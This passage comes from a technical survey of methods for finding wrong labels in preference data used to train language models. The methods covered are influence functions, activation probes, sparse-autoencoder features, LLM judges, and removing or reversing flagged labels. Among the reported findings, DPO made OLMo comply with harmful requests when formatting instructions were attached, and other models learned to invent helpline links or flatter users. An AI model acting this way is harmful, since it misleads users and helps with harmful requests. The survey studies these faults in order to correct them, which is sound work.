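Auditing can also happen during training. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give every comparison a weight w between 0 and 1 and replace the usual probability of the recorded label with:

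P(recorded label) = w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that DPO normally uses. With w = 1, the formula gives ordinary DPO. With w = 0.5, it gives 50% whatever the policy does, so the comparison has no effect on training. With w = 0, the formula reverses the label.

The algorithm first trains a policy with ordinary DPO. It then measures how strongly the policy favours the rejected response in each comparison, relative to the typical variation across the dataset. A label keeps its full weight if the policy favours the chosen response or only slightly favours the rejected one. Otherwise, the algorithm lowers the label's weight. It then trains the policy further with the new weights, and continues to alternate between reweighting and training.

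A penalty for lowering weights stops the algorithm from discounting every conflicting label. The penalty levels off once a weight is low enough, so the algorithm can still reverse a label completely if the conflict is strong.

#### How much one label can reveal

Most preference datasets have one label per comparison, and Luo and colleagues prove that this limits any detector. If 90% of careful raters would choose response A and the rest would choose B, a single label for B looks the same whether the rater preferred B or clicked the wrong button.

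If reversed labels were as common as correct ones, even the best possible test would misjudge a label with this probability:

error = 1 / (1 + e^|d|)

Here d is the true difference between the two responses' scores. A 90% preference corresponds to d = 2.20 and an error of 10%. When d = 1, the error is 27%.

Reversals are normally rarer than that, which makes them harder to pick out. Suppose random slips reverse 10% of the labels. In comparisons where 90% of raters prefer A, raters who prefer B and make no slip supply 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of all labels, and raters who prefer A but slip and choose B supply another 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. Half of the labels for B are therefore correct, so even a detector given the exact share of raters who prefer A could flag these labels with a precision of only 50%.

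Finding every reversal in a dataset of n comparisons requires score differences of about ln n. For 10,000 comparisons that is 9.2, a difference at which only about one careful rater in 10,000 would choose the lower-scoring response. Few real comparisons are that lopsided. Asking more raters about the same comparison avoids this limit but costs more.

#### Results with a language model

In simulations where all the reversed labels went against a strong preference, the method flagged 95% of them and only 0.8% of the correct ones. It did much worse when Luo and colleagues trained a real language model, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, on almost 20,000 comparisons with 10% to 30% of the labels reversed at random. It flagged about 30% of the reversed labels and 11% to 13% of the others. Its precision was between 24% and 50%, and was higher when more labels were reversed.

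The weighted method still produced good policies. A separate reward model compared their responses with those of a policy trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. With 30% of the labels reversed, the weighted method won 55.1% of the comparisons and ordinary DPO won 34.5%.

Two other results suggest caution in crediting the flags for this. The weighted method also won 52.8% of contests when no labels had been reversed. Some of the original labels may have been wrong, but the method may also help for reasons unrelated to errors. A rival method, PLC-DPO, did equally well on average, although it spread its corrections evenly over right and wrong labels. Evidently, a policy can improve a great deal without the training method identifying which labels are wrong.

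### Influence functions

The methods so far flag labels that clash with the rest of the dataset. An influence function instead estimates how each training label affects the reward model's performance on a small set of trusted comparisons. A label is suspect if giving it slightly more weight would make the model worse at predicting the trusted labels.

An auditor could measure this directly by retraining the model once for every comparison, but that would be far too expensive. The influence function gives an approximate answer from a single trained model:

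influence(i) = −g(trusted) · H⁻¹ · g(i)

The gradient g(i) describes how the penalty on comparison i changes as each of the model's parameters increases, and g(trusted) describes the same for the total penalty on the trusted comparisons. H measures how sharply the training loss curves around the model's current parameters, which determines how far they would move if a comparison were given more weight. A positive influence means that giving comparison i more weight would increase the total penalty on the trusted comparisons.

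A reward model might have only one parameter, the number of points it gives for confident wording. The rater in the Everest comparison chose the confident answer, so raising the parameter lowers the penalty on that comparison, with a gradient of, say, −0.5. In the trusted comparisons, the careful answers are labelled as better, so raising the parameter increases the penalty there, with a gradient of, say, 0.4. If H is 2, the influence is −0.4 × (−0.5) / 2 = +0.1, which is positive, so the rater's label is suspect. If the rater had chosen the careful answer, the gradient on the Everest comparison would have been positive and the influence negative.

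H is far too large to compute for a real model. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained about 42 million parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model, so H would have had about 42 million rows and columns. They used an approximation that needs only the gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 comparisons, preparing the gradients took about 11 hours and computing the influences took a minute and a half.

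#### Finding planted errors

Min and colleagues tested the method on systematic errors, which makes their experiment unusually relevant. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH and reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour the longer response. In a second dataset, they reversed 4.2% of the labels to favour the more sycophantic response. The trusted set for length contained 2,629 comparisons in which the chosen response was shorter, and the one for sycophancy contained 171 in which it was less sycophantic.

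They compared detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly picked reversed label as more suspicious than a randomly picked label they had left alone. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Detector | Length errors | Sycophancy errors |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Low predicted probability of the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy (uncertainty) of the prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
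| Mahalanobis distance from the trusted set | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours in the trusted set | 0.582 | 0.533 |

The last two detectors also used the trusted comparisons, but only to measure how unusual a training comparison was relative to them. Low predicted probability is the signal that confident learning uses. Min and colleagues appear to have taken it from a model trained on the labels being checked, without cross-validation, so their results may understate how well confident learning works.

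They also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick the better response. At the same false positive rate, the influence function detected 5 to 26 percentage points more of the reversed labels than either model did. Language models have improved a lot since then, so this is weak evidence of how a current one would do.

Even the influence function raised many false alarms. At thresholds that caught 80% of the planted errors, it also flagged 34% of the other labels in the length test and 51% in the sycophancy test. At those rates, only about 14% of the flagged labels in the length test and 6% in the sycophancy test would be planted errors. Some of the rest would be mistakes already in HH.

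#### Flags on the original labels

Min and colleagues also looked for those genuine mistakes. They applied the length detector to HH without planting any errors, and had people examine the 100 most suspicious comparisons alongside 100 random ones:

| Sample | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspicious | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

A flagged label was 3.6 times as likely to be wrong as a random one, which would make the method valuable for deciding which labels to send to a reviewer. Reversing flagged labels automatically would be much less safe, since it would have corrected 47 labels and made 38 correct ones wrong. The survey also covers only the top of the ranking, where precision should be highest.

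#### The choice of trusted comparisons

The results depend heavily on the trusted set. A small set may be enough, since Min and colleagues got accurate results with only 50 comparisons, but it has to resemble the training data. When they took the trusted comparisons from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC fell to 0.620.

The trusted set also has to contain correct labels, which is doubtful for the length set. Min and colleagues selected that set from HH's own validation data by keeping the comparisons in which the rater had chosen the shorter response. A detector built on it will tend to flag labels that favour long responses, whether or not the long response was better.

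Reversing the most suspicious 9.8% of the labels and retraining the reward model raised its accuracy from 50% to 64% on comparisons where the rater had preferred the shorter response, but lowered it from 45% to 38% where the rater had preferred the longer one. The change mostly shifted the reward model's preference towards short responses. Over both groups together, accuracy rose from about 47% to 49%, which is no better than guessing.

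A second experiment used the influences to correct a rater's habits instead of individual labels. Simulated raters scored responses on correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and an "expert" weighted these differently from a "non-expert". The researchers used 432 expert labels to find which of the non-expert's 8,218 labels did harm, and adjusted the non-expert's weights accordingly. Agreement between the two rose by 15.8%, from about 73%. This suggests that where errors follow a pattern, using flags to revise the instructions could take less work than correcting labels one by one, since one change could prevent many wrong labels, though real raters may not change their habits as easily as simulated ones.

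Removing flagged data has brought only a small gain so far. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) used about 8,500 comparisons between short summaries for training and 100 more for validation. Removing 10% of the training comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by 1.5%. To save computing time, the researchers left out the texts being summarised, so the model could not assess whether a summary was accurate. The method was therefore unlikely to flag cases where a rater had preferred a fluent but false summary.

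### When the model learns the raters' mistakes

All these methods can fail on the errors that matter most, because a model fitted to systematically wrong labels learns to reproduce them. In the earlier example, raters reverse 70% of the labels on one kind of comparison because the false answer sounds confident. Only 34% of the labels on those comparisons favour the correct answer, so a reward model that can distinguish them from other comparisons will give the correct answer a 34% chance of being preferred.

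Simple disagreement would then flag the labels that favour the correct answer. About four in five of those labels are right, and reversing them would leave every label in favour of the falsehood. Confident learning with a threshold of 0.70 would flag nothing, because the model gives the false answer a probability of only 66%. Ten reward models would probably all prefer the false answer, with little spread in their scores.

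These detectors can find systematic errors as long as the errors are a minority among comparisons the model treats as alike. If raters reverse only 30% of the labels in comparisons between a correct answer and a falsehood, 66% of the labels favour the correct answer. Simple disagreement then flags the labels that favour the falsehood, and about four in five of those are wrong. Confident learning would still miss these errors at a threshold of 0.70.

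Luo and colleagues point out the same weakness in their own method. It starts from a policy trained on the uncorrected labels, and if errors tied to some feature have biased that policy, the later steps preserve the bias. In simulations with such errors, the angle between the learned and true preferences was 0.591 after ordinary training and 0.566 with the weighted method. Training on correct labels gave 0.153, so the weighted method removed only about 6% of the excess angle caused by the errors.

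Influence functions can avoid the problem because the trusted labels add outside information. But the auditor has to suspect a particular bias and collect trusted labels without it. If the same raters label the trusted set just as hurriedly, the influence function will score labels with the same mistakes as helpful.

### Models trained on other people's labels

An auditor could instead use a reward model that was not trained on the labels under audit. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a small public reward model. One was trained only on datasets other than HH, including comparisons of summaries and of answers to questions. The other was also trained on HH.

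The version without HH training preferred the same response as the rater in 57% of HH comparisons, and the version with it in 74%. Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo judge the responses:

| Models that agreed with the rater | Share of HH comparisons | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 48% | 86% |
| Only the version trained on HH | 26% | 74% |
| Only the version not trained on HH | 8% | 47% |
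| Neither | 18% | 34% |

Training on HH removed more than half of the outside model's disagreements with the raters. Judging by GPT-4 Turbo's judgments, most of these had been false alarms, which is unsurprising because the outside model did little better than guessing on HH. But in about a quarter of the removed disagreements, GPT-4 Turbo also disagreed with the rater's label. Some of those labels were probably wrong, and the model had learned to predict them.

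The labels that both versions reject look the most suspicious, since GPT-4 Turbo agreed with only a third of them. This helps in choosing which labels to review, but it doesn't prove that the raters were wrong, because OpenAI also trained GPT-4 Turbo on human preferences and all three models may share a bias.

An outside model helps less if the raters who labelled its training data made the same mistakes. If those raters had reversed only 30% of the labels in comparisons like the Everest one, while the raters under audit reversed 70%, the outside model would score the correct answer higher. It would then flag the 66% of audited labels that favour the falsehood, and about 95% of those flags would be right. If its raters had also reversed 70%, the outside model would score the falsehood higher and flag the same correct labels as a model trained on the audited data.

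An outside model should therefore be good at finding mistakes peculiar to one group of raters, such as misreading their instructions, but it is less likely to find mistakes common to raters in general. For example, Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers were not involved in HH, and they too overlooked more factual errors when the wording was assertive.

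## Flags from a model's activations

Language models learn from ordinary text, before any training on preference labels, that water boils at a lower temperature on high mountains. If a model's activations represent that fact while it processes the two Everest answers, a probe could flag the label favoring "100 °C" even if most raters made the same mistake. A reward model trained on those raters' labels would instead have learned to score "100 °C" higher.

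### What a probe needs

The model has to represent the property in question, and some representations probably don't include correctness. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used text embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The paper excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, partly because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is right.

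The probe also has to respond to that property itself, not to something that often occurs with it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* describes an attempt to keep a Llama model from learning particular formatting habits, such as bold text, emojis or tables, targeting one habit at a time. In one version, the researchers used a linear probe for a single habit to decide which words to leave out of training. The trained model also used less of the other kinds of formatting, because the probe responded to formatting in general. Single features from a sparse autoencoder were more specific, but they reduced the targeted habit less. The researchers could see that the probe was too broad because a text search can count bold text, but no such search exists for falsehoods.

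Finally, the probe has to work on the comparisons being audited, which may differ a lot from its training examples. *Concept Influence* (2026) found that fast approximations for tracing a behaviour to its training data matched or beat ordinary influence functions at more than 20 times the speed, but performed worse when the data changed a lot.

### Learning from labels

The most direct way to build a probe for rater errors is to fit it on trusted labels, such as those for statements that experts have checked. What the probe learns then doesn't depend on the raters. But experts are expensive, and checked statements are often short and clear-cut, while many responses in preference data are long and only partly right.

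Preference labels are cheaper because they already exist. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking*, fitted a linear classifier at every layer of a language model, using chosen and rejected responses from a public dataset about safety. They combined the classifiers' outputs into a single reward R, and used it to calculate how much confidence to place in a label:

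confidence = e^(αR(chosen)) / (e^(αR(chosen)) + e^(αR(rejected)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with an added constant, α. If α is 1 and the rewards are 1 for the chosen response and 2 for the rejected one, the confidence is 27%. The idea is that training should treat the comparison as 27% evidence for the recorded label and 73% evidence for its opposite. (The formula printed in the paper has these weights the other way round, which looks like a slip.)

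After this training, safety classifiers rated an average of 21.4% of responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as unsafe, compared with 25.7% after ordinary DPO. Most of the improvement came from new training pairs, which Deng and colleagues made by having the model write responses and using the same reward to pair them. Ordinary DPO on these pairs lowered the figure to 22.8%, so the confidences account for only about 1.4 points.

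The experiment also provides little evidence about auditing human labels, because the labels it weighted came from the classifiers themselves. The classifiers learned from preference data, so they can pick up its systematic errors, as a reward model can.

### Learning from a change in behaviour

A probe can also learn from a behavior that a model shows only after training. Goodfire noticed that DPO made OLMo 2 7B comply with certain harmful requests, but only when they came with an instruction about the form of the response. When asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, the model refused before and after DPO. When "(no more than 50 words)" was added to the request, it refused before DPO but complied in 95% of attempts afterwards.

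Ai2 publishes intermediate versions of its models along with the training data, so Goodfire could search the 378,000 comparisons for the ones responsible. The search had four steps:

1. Collect examples of the change. Grok 4 wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and the researchers added one to three formatting instructions to each. The models from before and after DPO answered every request 100 times with the instructions and 100 times without, and GPT-5-mini scored the answers for toxicity. The researchers kept the 150 requests for which only the model from after DPO gave harmful answers, and only with the instructions.
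2. Compute the behaviour vector. For each of the 150 requests, run the model from before DPO over both models' answers and average its activations across each answer. Subtract the average for the earlier model's answer from the average for the later model's answer. The mean of the 150 differences is the probe.
3. Compute a vector for each comparison in the same way, by subtracting the average for the rejected response from the average for the chosen one.
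4. Rank the comparisons by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the behaviour vector.

The last step uses cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1:

similarity = (b · v) / (|b| × |v|)

Here b is the behaviour vector and v is the vector for one comparison. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If b is [3, 4] and v is [4, 3], the similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96, so training on this comparison should encourage the behaviour. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns v into [−4, −3] and the similarity into −0.96. If v is [4, −3], the similarity is zero, so the comparison is unrelated to the behaviour. The similarity doesn't depend on the length of the vectors, so a comparison between two nearly identical responses can rank as high as one between two very different responses.

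In the real data, the similarities ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. All the activations came from the pre-DPO model, which had not been trained on the labels being audited.

Goodfire also checked that the probe's result was more than a correlation. Adding the behaviour vector to the earlier model's activations made the model comply much more often with harmful requests that included formatting instructions, but hardly affected its answers to harmful requests without them.

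#### Retraining on the edited data

The researchers removed the 30,000 highest-ranked comparisons, about 8% of the data, and repeated DPO. They tested the new model on 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions, taken from real users' conversations. The rate of harmful responses was 63% lower than after training on the full data. When they instead kept the 30,000 comparisons and swapped their labels, the rate was 78% lower.

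Swapping also slightly lowered the model's score on a mathematics test, and both changes made it refuse slightly more harmless requests.

Goodfire suggests that the larger effect of swapping labels is evidence that the original labels were systematically wrong. This evidence is weak because a swapped label teaches the model to refuse where it would have complied, which should reduce compliance whether or not the original label was wrong.

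The ranking also pointed to where the problem came from. Twenty language models had written the responses, and some had written many more of the top-ranked ones than others. Dropping every comparison that involved one of the four worst models reduced the harmful behaviour by 84%, but probably removed much more of the data. If all 20 models had contributed equally, it would have removed about 37% of the comparisons.

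#### Whether the flagged labels were wrong

These labels came from GPT-4o, not human raters. It graded several responses to each prompt against a rubric. The highest-graded response became the chosen one, and the rejected one was picked at random from the rest. The experiment shows that a probe can find comparisons behind a fault in AI-made labels, but human raters may make different mistakes.

Some of the flagged labels are also open to dispute. In all five of the highest-ranked comparisons, the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses. One prompt asks for a crude trading card about a real American football player, and another asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. A developer that allows satire might well keep the poem's label.

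The other end of the ranking includes a request for a sarcastic critique of a children's television show, where the chosen response refuses. That label also looks like an error, but the probe ranks it among the least suspicious in the dataset. The probe seems to measure more whether the label favours compliance over refusal than whether the request is harmful, so an audit that relied on it would miss labels that teach a model to refuse too much.

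Goodfire measured how the edits changed the model but did not measure how many of the 30,000 labels were wrong, so the precision of the flags is unknown. The method also needs a model that has already trained on the faulty data and someone who has noticed what went wrong.

### Finding features without labels

*Anatomy of Post-Training* describes a way to look for faults in preference data before training, without examples of those faults. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had not yet gone through DPO. They then ran the model over Dolci, a set of roughly 260,000 comparisons used to train Olmo 3, and recorded which features were active in each response.

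Features that tend to be active together count as one concept. The researchers grouped comparisons whose responses involved similar concepts, regardless of which response the label favoured. For each concept and group, they calculated:

difference = (average lead of the chosen response inside the group) − (average lead outside it)

The lead is how much more often the concept's features appear in the chosen response than in the rejected one. Chosen responses may be longer and so contain more of almost every feature. Subtracting the outside average removes that general effect. The researchers kept a result only if it had the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

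These differences closely predicted how the model changed after DPO, with an R² of 0.9 across concepts, where 1 is a perfect fit. A version that grouped comparisons by prompt reached 0.58. Many of its groups held only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 comparisons, which is probably too few to have a visible effect.

One of the groups contained requests for resources on sensitive topics. After DPO, the model added more links to its answers to such requests, and almost all of them were made up. A hurried rater might prefer an answer with a link to a helpline without clicking on it, so many raters could make the same error. The features only indicated that the labels favoured links, and the researchers had to check the links to find out that they were fake.

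The search also found a group in which the chosen responses flattered users who had asked nonsensical physics questions. General tests of sycophancy showed little change after DPO, and a separate sycophancy probe found few clear cases elsewhere in the data, so an auditor looking for sycophancy in general could easily have missed this group.

#### Safety features in a reward model

The Dolci search finds patterns, which people then have to interpret. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, give each comparison its own score. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons about safety, then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on each reward model's activations. For every feature, they added up its activity over all the chosen responses and over all the rejected ones:

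feature score = (chosen − rejected) / (chosen + rejected + C)

C is the average total activity of a feature, and it stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the relevance to safety of the features with the largest positive or negative scores, and the researchers used 32 with the highest rating. They treated features with positive scores as safe and those with negative scores as unsafe.

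The safety score of a comparison is the activity of the safe features minus that of the unsafe ones, per token of the chosen response, minus the same figure for the rejected response. A low score suggests that the rater chose the less safe response. The paper's examples of negative scores include these four:

| Request | Chosen response | Rejected response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use someone's personal information without getting caught | Explains how to avoid getting caught | Advises against it | −2.28 |
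| Make an animated GIF from a copyrighted cartoon | Gives steps and a legal warning | Refuses | −3.94 |
| "Poison the atmosphere" in a story | Gives writing advice | Refuses | −1.39 |
| Say some rude things | Lists mild insults | Swears at the user | −7.26 |

Only the first label is clearly wrong. The third is clearly right, since the user wanted help with fiction. The fourth has the most suspicious score, even though the rater chose the milder response.

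Removing the lowest-scoring comparisons still improved the reward models a little. The gain was largest when the researchers removed 4% of the data. This table gives accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, a public test for reward models:

| Comparisons removed | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| Random 4% | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| 4% picked by the reward model's own scores | 92.8% | 94.5% |
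| 4% picked by the safety features | 94.2% | 96.5% |

Some of this may be chance. For the 1-billion-parameter model, removing data at random gave results between 91.2% and 93.0%, depending on the amount removed.

The features had a much larger effect when Shi and colleagues used them to corrupt the labels. Reversing the labels of the 5% of comparisons with the highest safety scores lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy from 92.3% to 71.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at about 90%. Reversing a random 5% left safety accuracy unchanged. The features evidently identify the comparisons from which the model learns safety, but finding those is easier than finding comparisons with wrong labels.

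The method also depends on the labels, because GPT-4o rates only whether a feature is relevant to safety, and the labels determine which features count as safe. If most raters voted against refusals, as visitors to chatbot arenas do, the features for refusal would count as unsafe and the method would flag the wrong comparisons. Like a reward model's disagreement with its own training labels, the method can find shared errors only while they are in the minority.

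#### Reversing votes against refusals

Movva and colleagues let people decide which preferences are bad. They compute an embedding of each response, rather than using the activations of the model in training, then subtract one embedding from the other and train a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. It has 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical comparison. GPT-5 reads five comparisons in which a feature is strong and describes what they have in common, and GPT-5-mini checks the description on 300 others. They use the preference labels only after this, in a regression that estimates how each feature affects the vote between responses of similar length.

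On LMArena, a public chatbot arena, the feature with the largest effect was refusing the user's request, which lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response had correctly refused a toxic request, and the other often contained unsafe content. In HH, by contrast, responses that complied with violent or illegal requests were 14 points less likely to win.

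The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the arena comparisons where the feature was strongest, then trained a Llama reward model with 3 billion parameters on the edited data. They tested it on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing would pick the right response 25% of the time. Accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% with 1,000 reversed. Results on the rest of the test, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

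The paper reports this as a 37% gain in safety, meaning that a reward model's accuracy rose by 37 percentage points. This figure doesn't measure how a chatbot trained with that reward model would behave. The original reward model did much worse than guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers, and the corrected one still got more than half of the cases wrong.

Many of the reversed votes were probably not rater errors, since the voters may have wanted what they voted for. Still, the result shows that correcting a fairly small number of labels can have a large effect when they all push in the same direction. It also shows that auditors don't always need a model's activations, because a refusal is visible in the text and a general-purpose embedding can detect it.

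### Comparing probes with a prompted judge

A much simpler way to check a label is to ask a strong language model about the two responses. Goodfire tested this by having GPT-5-mini score every response for toxicity, then ranking the comparisons by the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. It also tested a relative of influence functions, which looked for comparisons whose gradients matched those of 150 examples of the harmful behaviour. The costs of ranking all 378,000 comparisons were:

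| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Probe | About $30 (12 GPU-hours) |
| Gradient method | About $320 (128 GPU-hours) |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | About $500 |

When Goodfire removed or swapped 30,000 comparisons, the probe reduced the harmful behaviour most, but the judge and the gradient method both did better at the smallest number of removals. The second result would matter more to an auditor who wants experts to review the flags, because few teams can afford to have experts read 30,000 comparisons.

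The $30 also leaves out the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 examples, two models each answered two versions of 8,000 requests, 100 times per version, and GPT-5-mini had to score all 3.2 million answers. As a judge, it scored only 756,000 responses. At the same price per response, building the probe would have cost about $2,100 in scoring alone. A smaller search might have been enough, but a team looking for one behaviour in one dataset could easily spend more on a probe than on a judge.

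The judge was at a disadvantage in that its instructions covered only toxicity, while the probe learned from examples of the exact behaviour Goodfire wanted to remove. Asking the judge to also consider formatting instructions made no significant difference. The gradient method used the same 150 requests as the probe and still did worse at 30,000 removals, so having examples doesn't fully explain the probe's lead.

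Shi and colleagues also tried GPT-4o-mini as a judge with their smaller reward model. Removing the comparisons the judge ranked lowest gave a safety accuracy of at most 92.8%, against 94.2% for the safety features. But the judge may not have been measuring safety, because reversing the 5% of labels it ranked highest barely changed safety accuracy, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 89% to 77%. Both judges are also small models, well behind today's best, so neither study shows that a probe would beat a current frontier model.

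Features may have a clearer advantage when auditors don't know what to look for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the Dolci work, argues that a language model reading a dataset has to guess what another model will learn from it, whereas the second model's features directly measure what it will learn. Movva and colleagues compared their method with one that prompts a language model to suggest the principles behind people's choices. Theirs found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including the votes against refusals, which the other method missed. However, they also cite another prompting-based method that did find unsafe preferences in the arena data.

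The experiments with judges all concerned harmful content, which a judge can see in the responses. A confident falsehood, however, may look just like a correct answer. A judge that has learned about boiling points might simply choose the 70 °C answer, and then a probe would add nothing. A probe would help if confident wording swayed the judge's verdict while the judge's activations still separated the true answer from the false one. This could happen, since language models acting as judges favour sycophantic answers more than people do. Cundy and Gleave's experiments with lie detectors come closer to testing whether it does.

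## What to do with a flagged comparison

Goodfire's probe flagged 30,000 comparisons in OLMo's training data, and reversing their labels reduced the harmful behaviour more than removing the comparisons did. Developers can't count on the same result elsewhere, because reversing a correct label creates a new error. They could also keep the flagged labels but give them less weight, or send them to a reviewer. The best choice depends mostly on what share of the flags are correct.

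### Counting the errors that remain

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 comparisons have wrong labels, and a detector has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. It flags 1,600 of the wrong labels and 800 of the 8,000 correct ones, so 1,600 of its 2,400 flags are right, a precision of 67%. The 400 wrong labels it misses stay in the data whatever the developer does with the flags.

| Treatment of the 2,400 flagged labels | Labels left | Wrong labels left | Share wrong |
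|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Reverse | 10,000 | 1,200 | 12% |
| Remove | 7,600 | 400 | 5.3% |
| Review, with a 10% error rate | 10,000 | 640 | 6.4% |

Reversing the flagged labels corrects 1,600 of them but makes 800 correct ones wrong. Removing them leaves the smallest share of errors but discards 800 correct labels. Reviewing them leaves a slightly larger share of errors than removing them, but gives the developer 9,360 correct labels instead of 7,200.

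If the false positive rate is 25%, the detector flags 3,600 labels and only 44% of them are wrong. Reversing all the flagged labels would leave 2,400 wrong labels, or 24%, which is worse than doing nothing. Removing them would still cut the share of wrong labels to 6.3%, but would also discard 2,000 correct ones.

The general rule is simple. If the detector flags F labels with precision p, reversal corrects pF of them and spoils (1 − p)F:

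change in the number of wrong labels = (1 − p)F − pF = (1 − 2p)F

Reversing the flagged labels reduces the number of errors only if the detector's precision, p, is above one half. Precision depends on how common errors are, so reversing labels with the same detector can reduce errors in one dataset and add them in another. With the original rates but only 1,000 wrong labels in the data, the detector would flag 800 wrong labels and 900 correct ones, and reversing them all would leave 100 more errors than before.

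Removing flagged comparisons can work with a much less accurate detector. It lowers the share of wrong labels whenever the detector's true positive rate is higher than its false positive rate, because flagged labels are then wrong more often than labels in general.

Precision can also vary within a dataset. Suppose 500 of the comparisons are like the Everest one, and raters chose the confident falsehood in 350 of them. At the original rates, the detector flags 280 of the wrong labels and 15 of the correct ones, for a precision of 95%. Removing the flagged comparisons leaves 205, of which 34% are wrong. Reversing their labels instead leaves 17% of the 500 wrong. Removal does worse here because it leaves only 135 correct labels alongside the 70 errors the detector missed. A developer might therefore reverse flagged labels in groups where most labels are wrong and remove flagged comparisons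 elsewhere, after experts have checked a sample from each group.

### Giving a label less weight

Halving the weight of every flagged label in the example would leave the equivalent of 1,200 wrong labels out of 8,800, or 13.6%. A uniform cut gives a result between leaving the labels alone and removing them, which is the same as giving them zero weight. Weights are more useful if they differ between labels, as in Luo and colleagues' version of DPO, or between raters.

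Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn a trust value α for each rater while training the reward model:

P(the rater prefers A to B) = sigmoid(α × (r(A) − r(B)))

With α = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If A scores two points more than B, the predicted chance that the rater chooses A is 88%. With α = 0, the prediction is 50% whatever the scores are, so the rater's labels have no effect on the reward model. With α = −1, the same two-point lead gives 12%, and training treats a vote for B as evidence for A. Training raises α for raters who agree with the current scores and lowers it for raters who disagree.

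The labels alone don't determine which raters are adversarial. Flipping the sign of every score and every α doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so the method needs reliable raters to outnumber adversarial ones. In simulations where they did, it found the correct signs about 99% of the time. It also produced better policies than equal weighting on four simulated control tasks with adversarial raters.

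Real raters are rarely wrong so consistently. A rater who judges most comparisons well but believes false claims when they are stated confidently would get a positive α, so their label on the Everest comparison would keep its influence.

### A benchmark of 13 cleaning methods

The most thorough comparison of removal and reversal is PrefCleanBench, which Yeh and Li (2025) describe in *Clean First, Align Later*. It covers 13 methods. Ten of them are five detectors, each with one version that removes the flagged comparisons and one that reverses them:

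- GPT-4o scores both responses, and flags the label if the rejected one scores higher.
- Eight models trained on the dataset give an average reward gap, and the comparisons with the lowest gaps count as wrong.
- Six public reward models vote, and a label is suspect if all six prefer the rejected response.
- The same six models vote, but a majority of at least four is enough.
- A language model measures how much the prompt helps it predict each response, and the comparisons where this measure differs most in the wrong direction count as suspect.

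The other three methods only remove data. One keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags, another keeps 6,000 prompts with varied tags, and the third drops comparisons whose chosen response seems unrelated to the prompt or too easy to learn from.

Yeh and Li applied each method to four datasets: HH (about 161,000 training comparisons), PKU-SafeRLHF (73,000), UltraFeedback (55,000) and HelpSteer2 (8,700). UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, while the others involve human raters. They trained Llama 3 8B on the chosen responses and then with DPO, once on the original data and once on each cleaned version. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the new responses. GPT-4o also compared 200 responses from each model trained on cleaned data with those of the model trained on the original data.

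This table gives the average reward after removal, then after reversal:

| Detector | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Reward gap | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| All six reward models | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
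| Majority of the six | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
| Help from the prompt | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |

Removing flagged comparisons scored higher than reversing them in 16 of the 20 pairs. Removal also beat no cleaning in 13 cases, while reversal did so in only three, one of them by just 0.005. Majority voting with removal had the highest average reward of all 13 methods on every dataset.

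GPT-4o's comparisons favoured removal in 14 of the 20 pairs, with one tie. These comparisons use a "win-tie rate", which counts a tied response as a success for the cleaned model, so a cleaned model that was only as good as its competitor would score above 50%. After majority voting with reversal on PKU-SafeRLHF, the model had a win-tie rate of 55%, although its average reward had halved.

#### Why removal usually did better

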